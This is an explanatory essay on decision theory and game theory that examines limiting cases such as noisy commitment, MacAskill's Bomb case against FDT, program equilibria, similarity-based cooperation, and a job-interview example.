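
Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring strategies in which players randomise. Allowing these adds an equilibrium close to the original outcome. With the payoffs above, the follower prefers S whenever he thinks the leader more likely to have played S than C. If the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, a signal of C is equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is willing to randomise when he sees it. To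 make the leader willing to randomise too, the follower must answer a signal of C by playing S with probability

y = (1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε)

and must always answer a signal of S with S. The leader then expects 5 − ε/(1 − 2ε).

| Chance of a wrong signal (ε) | Leader's chance of playing S | Follower's chance of playing S after a signal of C | Leader's payoff | Leader's payoff in the pure equilibrium |
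|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 4.5 | 4 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.875 | 4 |
| 1% | 99% | 49.0% | 4.990 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 49.9% | 4.999 | 4 |

As the noise disappears, the leader's payoff approaches 5, which is what she gets with a perfect signal. But the follower's behaviour doesn't approach what a sensible follower would do with a perfect signal. He answers a signal of C by playing S almost half the time, though he would never play S if he knew the signal was true. This has almost no effect on the payoffs, because the signal of C hardly ever comes. The limiting case is therefore a safe guide to the leader's profits, but not to how the follower reacts to a surprise.

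For small ε there are three equilibria. The third is also mixed, but in it the leader rarely plays S and gets only slightly more than 4. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of which equilibrium players should settle on selects the one that gives the leader close to 5. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of the reply to games with more players. They show that, in games without special coincidences among their payoffs, at least one of the outcomes that backward reasoning supports without noise has equilibria close to it when the noise is small.

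In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had 120 economics students in Berlin play a similar game. Twenty pairs played with a perfect signal, twenty with a 1% error rate and twenty with a 10% error rate. Over five rounds, the number of leaders choosing S rose from 13 to 19 out of 20 at the 1% error rate, and from 7 to 14 at 10%. With a perfect signal it fell from 15 to 14, which Huck and Müller attributed partly to boredom. The students' choices count against Bagwell's result as a prediction about experienced players, though they don't show which equilibrium is more rational.

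Suppose the leader can also slip, with probability δ, playing C when he meant S or the reverse. When the follower expects S and sees a signal of C, he has to decide whether the leader slipped or the signal is wrong. If slips are more common than wrong signals, he should believe the signal. As long as the signal is right more than three quarters of the time, the leader then does best to aim for S, and nobody needs to randomise. If slips are rarer than wrong signals, Bagwell's pure result still holds. This is true however small δ and ε are, so to predict the outcome we need to know which of them is smaller as well as that observation is almost perfect.

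*The Fragility of Commitment* describes the same loss when the follower can see the leader's move perfectly but has to pay a small cost to look. A follower who is already sure of the move won't pay, so the leader has no reason to commit. The advantage returns if the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also finds a mixed equilibrium that keeps the full value of commitment in contests where the follower can pay for a more precise signal.

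### The electronic mail game

Randomising doesn't always close the gap. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein described two players who each choose plan A or plan B. A is usually the right plan, but sometimes B is, and only the first player knows which. Each player gets 10 if both choose the right plan. A player who chooses B alone loses 20, and in every other case a player gets 0. When B is right, the first player's computer sends a message to the second player's computer, which automatically acknowledges it. The first computer acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, so sooner or later the exchange stops.

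If it were common knowledge that B was right, meaning that both players knew it, both knew that they both knew it, and so on forever, they could both choose B and get 10. They can't reach common knowledge by e-mail. A second player who receives nothing should choose A, because A is probably right. If the first player's computer sends a message and gets no reply, either the message or the reply was lost. The message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because the reply was only at risk if the message arrived. If the message was lost, the second player is choosing A, so B is too risky for the first player. The same reasoning applies to a second player whose acknowledgement goes unanswered, and so on for each further message. Assuming that the first player chooses A when A is right, both choose A however many messages get through.

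A is strictly better at every step, so no other equilibrium, in which players randomise, restores the result. A lower chance of losing a message makes the exchange longer but doesn't change what the players do. They would have common knowledge only if the exchange never ended.

### The Bomb case

In Bagwell's game, a little noise changes the pure equilibrium. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which a small chance of error does not change FDT's recommendation but makes it possible to die by following it.

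*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) describes a case called Bomb, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it, and if she takes it she will burn to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict her choice. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and left the box empty if she predicted Left. The agent learns from a note that the prediction was Right. The predictor makes one mistake in 10²⁴ predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn what she does or be influenced by it.

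CDT and EDT both recommend that she pay the $100. FDT recommends that she take the bomb, because if her decision procedure had output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, and there would have been no bomb.

The story must specify that the simulated agent sees a bomb in the left-hand box, because FDT conflicts with the other theories only in that case. As a comment on the post points out, if she sees an empty box instead, the real agent can plan to take Left when the box is empty and Right when there is a bomb. The predictor will then forecast Left, so the box will almost always be empty, and if there is a bomb, FDT agrees with the other theories about what to do.

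On that reading, let ε be the error rate and D the amount of money that would be as bad for her as dying. A policy of taking Left despite the bomb has an expected cost of εD. A policy of taking Right costs about $100. FDT therefore recommends Left when

D < $100/ε

With an error rate of 10⁻²⁴, this is $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. An agent who values her life at more than this, or who won't trade it for money at all, should take Right according to FDT as well. If dying is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000, the figure used for the hitchhiker, the numbers are as follows.

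| Error rate | Expected cost of a policy of taking Left | Expected cost of a policy of taking Right | FDT recommends | Can someone with the Left policy face a bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | About $100 | Right | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 | About $100 | Either | Yes |
| 1 in 10²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁸ | $100 | Left | Yes |
| 0 | $0 | $100 | Left | No |

FDT's values change smoothly down to the last row, and its advice stays the same once the error rate is low enough. But with no errors, the advice to take Left is harmless, because nobody who would follow it ever sees a bomb. With any errors, somebody could see one, follow the advice and burn to death. For agents who would take Left, seeing a bomb is like Norton's growing sphere, in that the situation exists at every stage of the series but not at the limit.

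MacAskill thinks this recommendation refutes FDT. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will get her should choose the act with the highest payoff. The agent can see the bomb and knows what it does, so she doesn't need to calculate expected values. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of such things by saying that similar principles would work for approximate certainty. This seems right, because if she were only 99% sure that the bomb was real, paying $100 would still be the obvious way to stay alive.

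*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) replies that people who would take Left almost never end up in this position. They keep both their lives and their $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. The paper quotes a comment comparing MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed, when they should be judged on what they knew as they boarded. But the passengers have no choice left once the plane is falling, while the agent facing the bomb can still save her life by taking Right and paying $100. An FDT agent would answer that only people who would take Left even after seeing the bomb get to keep their $100 in all the other cases.

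Abram Demski, who works on theories of this kind, states the reply more carefully in comments on MacAskill's post. He thinks we should evaluate a policy by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees anything. MacAskill objects to this standard in the post. Suppose I used to think I preferred avocado sandwiches, and have since found out that I prefer hummus. By my earlier beliefs, I should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that a policy can take account of what I find out, and that the best policy by my earlier beliefs was to choose whichever sandwich I turned out to like. He is right about the sandwiches, because no one chose the fillings by predicting my response, so the best policy and the best act agree. They differ in the Bomb case because the agent's response to a bomb affects how likely she is to see one.

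Demski also says that nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-specified way of getting agents into it. With a perfect predictor, someone who would take Left can never end up facing a bomb. With MacAskill's predictor this can happen, but if eight billion such people each played once a second, it would take about four million years on average for one of them to see a bomb.

Both sides can accept all of these numbers. A defender of FDT weights the one death by its probability, which makes it negligible. MacAskill asks about the person who is facing that death, and the low probability does not help her. Demski notes that game theorists have a similar choice between requiring a strategy to be best from the start of the game and requiring it also to be best at every later point. FDT drops the second requirement. In Bagwell's game with a perfect signal, that requirement rules out a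 follower who plays C whatever he sees.

MacAskill can accept that a policy of taking Left is a good one to have. He suggests evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its own consequences. Before the prediction, it could then be best to become a person who would take Left, even though taking it would still be irrational. His opponents object that Guaranteed Payoffs implies that the hitchhiker shouldn't pay once she is safe in the city, and anyone who accepts the principle because of the bomb has to accept that implication as well.

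The case may also depend too heavily on its stated error rate. Another comment on MacAskill's post says that an agent in this position has more likely been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor is right only 99% of the time. The overall chance of an error is then about 10⁻⁸, and FDT recommends Left only if she values her life at less than $10 billion. A doubt that most people would regard as trivial has lowered the threshold by a factor of 10¹⁶. Nobody could know a real predictor's error rate to 24 decimal places, so the version of the case that looks most damaging to FDT is also the furthest from any decision a person could face.

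### Testing a limiting case

To check whether a result holds close to the limit, we first identify the quantity that is at its extreme. There may be more than one, as with the wrong signals and the slips in Bagwell's game. We then move the quantity slightly away from its extreme and see whether the verdict changes and whether new situations become possible. The last column of this table lists situations that can arise only if there is some error.

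| Problem and theory | Quantity | Verdict near the limit | Verdict at the limit | Possible only with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, EDT | Predictor's error rate | One box | One box | A two-boxer who finds the million |
| Parfit's hitchhiker in the city, EDT | Driver's error rate | Refuse | Pay | A rescued traveller who refuses |
| Bagwell's game, pure strategies | Chance of a wrong signal | Leader plays C | Leader plays S | A follower who is misled |
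| Bomb, FDT | Predictor's error rate | Left | Left | Someone who sees the bomb and takes it |

If the verdict changes close to the limit, the limiting case is a bad guide to nearby cases, and we should work with those directly. Even if the verdict stays the same, we still have to look at the situations that the limiting case rules out. EDT gives the lucky two-boxer in Newcomb's problem a weight that shrinks with the error rate, so she can't change its verdict. FDT treats the person who takes the bomb in the same way. MacAskill asks whether this is justified, and the continuity of FDT's values doesn't answer his question.

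MacAskill objects that FDT's advice in Newcomb's problem could depend on a tiny physical change, at the point where whatever fills the box starts to count as a model of the agent's reasoning. Demski replies that every theory's advice flips somewhere, for example when one option's value rises slightly above another's. That kind of flip is harmless because the options are worth almost the same on either side of it, as they are for EDT when the predictor's accuracy is close to 50.05%. But if an infallible predictor either models the agent or doesn't, FDT's comparison jumps from $1,000 in favour of two-boxing to $999,000 in favour of one-boxing. The change can be gradual for an agent who is unsure whether the predictor models her. If she gives probability w to its modelling her, one-boxing is better by w × $1,000,000 − $1,000, which is zero when w is 0.1%.

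Finally, a result that holds near the limit may fail farther from it. The equilibrium that preserves the leader's advantage in Bagwell's game disappears when more than a quarter of the signals are wrong. For an agent who values her life at $1,000,000, FDT stops recommending the box with the bomb once the predictor makes more than about one mistake in 10,000.

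## Can theories built on perfect copies be extended to imperfect ones?

Hardly anyone will ever play against an exact copy of themselves, so researchers have tried to extend results about copies to agents who are similar but not identical. Some still ask what a player should do when the other player reasons much as she does, and they try to specify what that similarity consists of. Others ask which disposition or computer program someone should choose before the game starts, and they weaken the assumption that the players can read each other perfectly.

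### Copies, simulations and calculators

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an FDT agent playing against her exact copy represents the output of their shared decision procedure as a variable, F, and models both players' acts as depending on F. She calculates that setting F to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and gets her 3, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and gets her 1, so she cooperates.

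In Newcomb's problem, a faithful simulation only adds steps between F and the contents of box B. F determines what the simulated agent does, which determines the forecast, which determines what is in the box. So in her model, setting F to "one box" fills box B.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend their example of the two calculators to distinguish subjunctive dependence from other relations. A scribe who copies down one calculator's display depends on it causally, which they count as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if somebody had bought a green one in Paris.

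To apply FDT, an agent needs a diagram of what depends on F, and Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she already has one. Pearl explained how to work out a diagram of causes from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

They can still handle a predictor who is right 99% of the time by adding a second variable, which has a 99% chance of being "accurate" whatever the agent does. When it is accurate, the forecast matches F, and when it isn't, the forecast is the opposite of F. They therefore treat the fallible predictor as a perfect one whose answers are sometimes flipped. The same method works for a copy who sometimes presses the wrong button, or for anything else that computes the right function and is then subject to random interference.

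### Agents who are only similar

Many imperfect matches fail on particular kinds of input rather than at random. A calculator that ignores everything after the decimal point might have agreed with an ordinary calculator on 99 of the last 100 sums, because only one of them involved decimals. Both calculators give the same answer for 6288 + 1048, but for 2.5 + 2.5 the ordinary one gives 5 and the other gives 4. Treating the faulty calculator as a perfect one with a 1% chance of error would be wrong for both sums, because it always gets the first right and the second wrong.

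People are even harder to treat as imperfect copies. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, have made the same choice in 80 of the last 100 dilemmas they both faced. Bob may work through the same considerations as Ann but occasionally get distracted, in which case FDT's noisy-copy method applies. Or he may follow a habit that usually leads to the same choice, in which case supposing that Ann's procedure gave a different output shouldn't change what Bob does. The agreement rate is 80% in both cases, but FDT's verdict depends on whether Ann and Bob compute the same function. Theorists have no agreed rule for deciding whether two minds do so, let alone whether they do so to degree 0.8.

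MacAskill doubts that there is always an answer to whether two systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't and omits it whenever ours does. He thinks that whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what we take the minus sign to mean.

Defenders of FDT can reply that only the part of a person that makes the decision needs to match. Two strangers who see that a game rewards coordination may do the same short calculation and reach the same answer, even if their minds differ in most other ways. This makes useful matches much more common than copies of whole minds. But the agent then has to know which part of her mind is making the decision. If she wavers over Newcomb's problem, influenced by her temper and the last article she read, that part includes much more than a short calculation.

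FDT has no rule for when two situations are similar enough to count as the same input, and Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which this becomes a practical problem. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If he supposes that FDT recommends against having children, he must suppose that his father probably had none, and so that he himself would probably not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent would. A defender could object that the father's situation was different, since the two men lived at different times and knew different things. That may be right, but the objection needs a rule for deciding which differences matter, and FDT doesn't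 provide one.

Schwarz raises the same difficulty more generally, asking whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output in one problem can hold its outputs in other problems fixed. If she can't, FDT may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. She can ignore this question when she faces an exact copy in an identical situation, but not when she faces a similar agent in a similar situation.

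Schwarz has two further worries about supposing something mathematically false. First, mathematicians accept that anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT recommends one-boxing, supposing otherwise would imply both that box B is empty and that it is full. Second, someone who stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic while supposing that one of their consequences is false no longer has beliefs that obey the laws of probability. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians often reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas an FDT agent may know what FDT recommends. Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't suppose only that she is the kind of agent who picks a certain act. Such agents are possible, so this supposition isn't contradictory, but she would still have to decide how many other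 people to suppose are different too.

### Looking for a usable match

A 2026 variant called pragmatic FDT does not use a general definition of sameness. An agent who follows it works out what CDT recommends and what she can expect from it. She then looks for processes that match her own decision process once she relabels inputs and outputs, so MacAskill's two calculators count as a match under this test. For each candidate, she finds the best way of acting if the match is real and weights the result by her probability that the match is real. She acts that way if the weighted result is better than what she expects from the CDT option, and otherwise she does what CDT recommends.

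The evidence for a match gets weaker, and harder to collect, as the other process gets less like the agent's own. Near-identical copies and faithful simulations hardly need checking. The same code on different machines needs more, because a hardware fault or a difference in timing could break the match. Different code for the same task, such as two chess programs that always pick the same move, needs more still. The hardest cases are processes that match only in a single kind of situation. Two negotiators from the same culture, for example, might respond in the same way to a low offer and have nothing else in common. If the agent can't see inside the other process, she can test it on many inputs and look for ones where its output differs from hers. Someone who claims to be a predictor should face randomised trials, in case he is relying on something like a gene.

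With this weighting, we can calculate when an agent should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Let w be her probability that the match is real, and assume that the other player defects if it isn't. Cooperating is then worth 3w and defecting is worth 1, so she should cooperate when w is more than 1/3. If an unmatched player would cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth w + 5(1 − w), so w must be more than 1/2. If he would decide by tossing a coin, the threshold is 3/7. When w is 3/7, the chance that both players choose alike is 3/7 + 1/2 × 4/7, or 5/7, which is also the threshold above which EDT recommends cooperation.

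So an agent can act on partial likeness without a theory of what would follow if something impossible were true, but she has to treat likeness as the probability that the other agent matches her exactly. That suits a program that may or may not be running her code, but it is an odd way to describe a friend who she knows is similar to her but not identical.

The relabelling can also produce spurious matches. If an agent cooperates and a stranger defects, their choices match perfectly once we relabel his defection as cooperation. This match is useless because it wouldn't hold if she chose differently, and she can discover this only by comparing their choices across many situations. She may have no such record for a one-off decision, in which case pragmatic FDT gives the same advice as CDT. How often the two theories differ therefore depends on how good the agent is at finding matches.

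### Gauthier's translucent agents

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked instead what sort of person it is advantageous to be. He compared people who cooperate when they expect cooperation in return with people who defect whenever it benefits them. In his prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector gets 1, two cooperators get 2/3 each, two defectors get 1/3 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0.

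If everybody is transparent, meaning that people can see one another's dispositions, conditional cooperators recognise each other and get a payoff of 2/3, while defectors get 1/3 from everyone. Gauthier thought real people were translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When one meets a defector, she mistakes him for a cooperator and he exploits her with probability q. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1/3. The average payoffs are

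Conditional cooperator: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

Defector: 1/3 + 2rq/3

The cooperator gains 1/3 whenever recognition works and loses 1/3 whenever a defector fools her. The defector gains 2/3 whenever he exploits someone. Multiplying both lines by 3 and rearranging, the cooperator does better when

p/q > (r + 1)/r

| Share of conditional cooperators (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
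| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

If cooperators recognise each other 90% of the time and get exploited 20% of the time, the ratio of these rates is 4.5. At that ratio, the disposition to cooperate is advantageous in a population where half are cooperators, but not where only a quarter are.

The result for transparent people therefore still holds when there is some error. When q is zero, conditional cooperation is better than defecting however rare cooperators are, and when q is small it is still better unless they are very rare. Gauthier also avoids FDT's problem of sameness, because two people can recognise each other as cooperators even if they reason in different ways. He does need values for p and q, though. His formula treats them as fixed, but in practice defectors have a reason to get better at hiding what they are, and cooperators at spotting them.

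The formula compares dispositions, so it doesn't settle what to do once the other player has recognised you and is about to cooperate. Defecting at that point yields 1, while cooperating yields 2/3. Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational, acting on it is rational too. MacAskill judges acts and dispositions separately, which lets a causal decision theorist accept the calculation and still call the act of cooperating a mistake.

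### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can be completely transparent, so game theorists have used them to study Gauthier's easy case exactly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's source code and then picks an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by replacing only their own program.

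Moshe Tennenholtz introduced this equilibrium concept in 2004. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this program CliqueBot. Two players who submit it get 3 each. A player who switches to anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The players needn't resemble each other, but their programs have to match character for character, so both programs defect if one player adds a blank line.

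In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues removed the need for identical code. Their programs search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with them, and cooperate if they find one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, allows two such programs to cooperate even though each needs a proof about the other. The theorem is that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S itself.

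Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so S would be true. This reasoning works inside the formal system, so the system proves that if S is provable, then S is true. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves S, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. They can do so even if different people wrote them in different styles. As long as the system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit such a program. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could have earned 5 by defecting. A bigger drawback is that the argument assumes the programs can search through proofs of any length.

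In 2019, Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which looks for a proof of up to k characters that its opponent will cooperate and defects if it finds none. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though it might seem that each would have to prove that the other proves that it proves something, and so on, which no short proof could contain. But searching for proofs of that length can take a lot of computation. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, a program that tries every string of 20 characters has 10⁴⁰ to check, and useful proofs are much longer than that.

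Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection, even between copies of a program that sounds friendlier than DupocBot. This program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Let S be the statement that both copies defect. If S had a proof, both copies would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem S is provable, and both defect. Exact copies are guaranteed to act alike, but whether they cooperate or defect depends on the program they share.

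Caspar Oesterheld replaced proof with simulation in another paper of 2019. If each program simulates the other and copies what it does, neither ever finishes, because each simulation contains another. His program cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program against itself and copies the result. Each new layer has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain stops after 1/ε runs on average, or 100 runs if ε is 0.01. The last run always cooperates, and every earlier layer copies it. Someone who submits a program that always defects gets 1 + 4ε on average, or 1.04, rather than 3. Oesterheld's program still has a chance ε of cooperating with that defector. Setting ε to zero would remove that chance and make the copying perfect, but the programs would then never produce an answer.

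Each of these programs requires less similarity than CliqueBot, but each still reads the other program's entire code without error. The results also answer Gauthier's question of what to submit in advance. A player's choice of program changes what the other program reads, so a causal decision theorist can accept every result, just as both camps agree on what program to submit to a code-reading Newcomb predictor. The results don't help an agent who is already deciding in a separate room from her near-copy to determine whether to treat his choice as following from hers.

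### A single noisy number

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) also studies people who submit programs, but relaxes the assumption that the programs can read each other. Each program receives only a number, which can be noisy, measuring how different the two programs are.

In the main example, mutual cooperation gets each player G, mutual defection gets each 1, and a lone defector gets G + 1 while the other player gets 0. Each player submits a threshold, and their program cooperates if the number it receives is no greater than that threshold. This number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each program and uniformly between 0 and 1. If one player submits 1/2 and the other 3/4, the gap is 1/4, so the first player's program cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, and the second's if its noise is at most 1/2.

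If both submit 1, they always cooperate. Suppose one of them lowers her threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most 1/2. The gap is now x, so the other player cooperates with probability 1 − x and she cooperates with probability 1 − 2x. In this game a player gets G whenever the other cooperates, plus 1 whenever she defects herself. Her expected payoff is therefore

G(1 − x) + 2x = G − (G − 2)x

With G = 3, she loses x by trying to take advantage. She would gain if G were less than 2, so the cooperative equilibrium exists only when cooperation is valuable enough. Programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

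The result holds even if the noise isn't small. If the noise ranges from 0 to some other maximum, both players can submit that maximum as their threshold and always cooperate. As the maximum shrinks to zero, so does the threshold, and at zero the program cooperates only when it measures no difference, which is CliqueBot's rule. A more generous threshold would fail without noise. If both players submitted 1 and the measurements were exact, one of them could switch to 1/4. The gap would be 3/4, which is within the other player's threshold but outside her own, so she would defect against a cooperator. In this example, then, the result about identical programs is the limit of a series of results about imperfect measurement.

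The shape of the noise matters more. Oesterheld and colleagues consider noise with a single most likely value, such as a bell curve, and set G to 2. The players then submit the same threshold in every equilibrium, and that threshold is no higher than the noise's most likely value. With a bell curve, even two identical programs therefore cooperate at most half the time.

They also prove that a difference signal, even one that can only be 0 or 1, can support any outcome that gives each player more than she could guarantee herself, which is as much as full transparency can do. But the signal in the proof is 0 only if both players submitted exactly the intended programs, so the theorem in its most general form still relies on perfect recognition.

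A second theorem uses more natural measures of similarity, under which nothing is more similar to a program than a copy of it. Under some further conditions, the equilibrium that is best for both players gives them equal payoffs. One condition is that a player's gain from defecting doesn't depend on what the other does. Yudkowsky and Soares's million-dollar dilemma meets this condition, but the version with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 doesn't, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

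Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether learning programs could find such equilibria by training pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of about −5.26. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents. Of these runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77, a little over halfway from full defection to full cooperation.

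The first set of runs shows why the pretraining was needed. Cooperating with similar programs benefits a program only if the other one already does the same, so a network that starts at random has nothing to gain from it. Even the pretrained networks quickly unlearned some of their cooperation once they started adjusting to each other. The experiment shows that similarity-based cooperation can persist to some extent between programs that aren't identical, but it gives little reason to think they would discover it on their own.

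### How much likeness is enough?

Three papers from 2026 allow for degrees of knowledge between none and full. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a set of probabilities for which program the other player submitted. The game ranges from the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where a program learns nothing about the other, to the fully transparent game, where it is certain of the right program. In their experiments, greater transparency allowed equilibria to sustain more cooperation. It also led to more cooperation in an evolutionary model in which strategies that earn more become more common.

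*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) gives an exact threshold for when a player gains by becoming slightly more likely to cooperate. Each player sets a number, and her chance of cooperating rises with her own number and, γ times as strongly, with the other player's. Both start with a 50% chance of cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating instead of defecting then lowers a player's average payoff by 1.5, while the other player's cooperation raises it by 3.5. If she raises her number slightly, the other player's chance of cooperating rises by γ times as much as her own. She gains if 3.5γ is more than 1.5, which means γ must exceed 3/7.

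This is the same 3/7 as in the calculation for pragmatic FDT. In both cases, an increase in the agent's cooperation goes with an increase 3/7 as large in the other player's. The arithmetic for partly similar players is therefore the same whether one player's program reads the other's number or the two merely reason alike. A causal decision theorist will accept this calculation only in the first case, where the agent affects what the other program does.

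The threshold determines only which way a player should move from the starting point. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn the strength of the coupling as well, networks that started above the threshold reached high payoffs, but those that started with no coupling didn't reliably develop it. The model also assumes that each program has full access to the other's numbers.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a theorem that extends the result for exact copies to similar agents. Let b be an agent's probability that, if she changes her strategy, the other player will make the same change. In the paper, a shared strategy is an equilibrium if, given b, no player expects to gain by changing it. When b is 0, this is the usual equilibrium of game theory, and when b is 1, the shared strategy must be whichever is best for the players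 when they all use it.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent in a pair of defectors gets 1 if she keeps defecting and expects 2b if she switches to cooperation. In a pair of cooperators, she gets 2 if she keeps cooperating and expects b + 3(1 − b) if she defects. In both cases, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when b is above 1/2. Kundu and colleagues report the same threshold for their prisoner's dilemma, above which mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium of this kind.

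They also bound how much the players can lose by not being exact copies. In a two-player game, an equilibrium of this kind falls short of the best shared strategy by at most 1 − b times the range of possible payoffs. If the range is 3 and b is 0.95, the loss is at most 0.15. The bound is weaker with more players, because they all have to follow the change. For ten players who are all 95% similar in this sense, it is about 37% of the range. For some games and some values of b between 0 and 1, no such equilibrium exists.

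Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly as a description of behaviour, and don't claim that a rational agent should reason this way. They note that a causal decision theorist who regards likeness as mere correlation will defect whatever the value of b. The agent also needs a way to estimate b, and a record of agreement isn't enough, as the decimal-dropping calculator shows.

To see what happens in practice, they had nine language models play a prisoner's dilemma, telling each one how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. One defected at every score, one chose more or less at random, and one cooperated most often at 80% and never at the highest scores.

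They then told five of the models whether the score came from answers to moral dilemmas, a personality test, or sequences of random coin tosses, which have no bearing on how anyone will play. The source made little difference to most of the models, and only two treated the coin-toss score as noise. Even those two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when that score reached 100%. People may make a similar mistake. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

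## Do ordinary decisions share the structure of the limiting cases?

We judge strangers by their faces, their tone of voice and a few minutes of conversation, without an exact measure of how similar they are to us. In 2014 Nate Soares, who later set out FDT with Yudkowsky, argued that such judgments are enough to make Newcomb-like problems the normal case in human life. People constantly reveal how they make decisions through expressions, posture and habits that they mostly can't control, and others act on this information. Soares thinks perfect mind-readers only make this pattern easier to see, and that the real edge cases are decisions nobody else can foresee.

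Soares notes that people seldom hire somebody, share a flat or make a business deal before getting to know the other person, which largely means learning how that person decides. When he worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and he pitched it to each of them according to what he expected them to like. He says this put the team leads in Newcomb-like situations. The example is rather weak, because a team lead probably lost little by hearing one pitch instead of another. Soares concedes that other people's knowledge of how we decide often affects our payoffs too little to matter. He needs a case where it affects them a lot, and he offers a job interview.

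### The job interview

A candidate can act boldly or timidly in a job interview. If she comes across as confident, she gets a job worth $100,000 however she acts. If she comes across as shy, she doesn't get the job, and acting boldly also gets her laughed at, which is as bad for her as losing $10.

| | Comes across as confident | Comes across as shy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
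| Acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

Soares stipulates that a person who knows she will be timid comes across as shy beforehand, and one who knows she will be bold comes across as confident. Let c be the candidate's probability that she has already come across as confident. Under CDT, acting timidly is worth 100,000c and acting boldly is worth 100,000c − 10(1 − c), so timidity is better by up to $10. But a candidate who knows she will reason this way comes across as shy when she walks in, so she gets nothing.

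The interviewer doesn't have to be a good judge of character. If his impression matches her later conduct with probability p, whichever way she acts, then EDT gives

V(bold) = 100,000p − 10(1 − p)

V(timid) = 100,000(1 − p)

Boldness is worth more than timidity when p is above about 50.0025%. At 60%, boldness is worth $59,996 and timidity is worth $40,000. The stakes are a moment's embarrassment and a salary, which are even more lopsided than the stakes in Newcomb's problem.

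Soares agrees that a CDT agent who knew about the interview in advance would commit to being bold, because the commitment would cause her to appear confident. CDT's advice is bad only if the candidate is still deciding after the interviewer has formed his impression. That may never happen in a real interview, because the interviewer keeps watching her while she decides.

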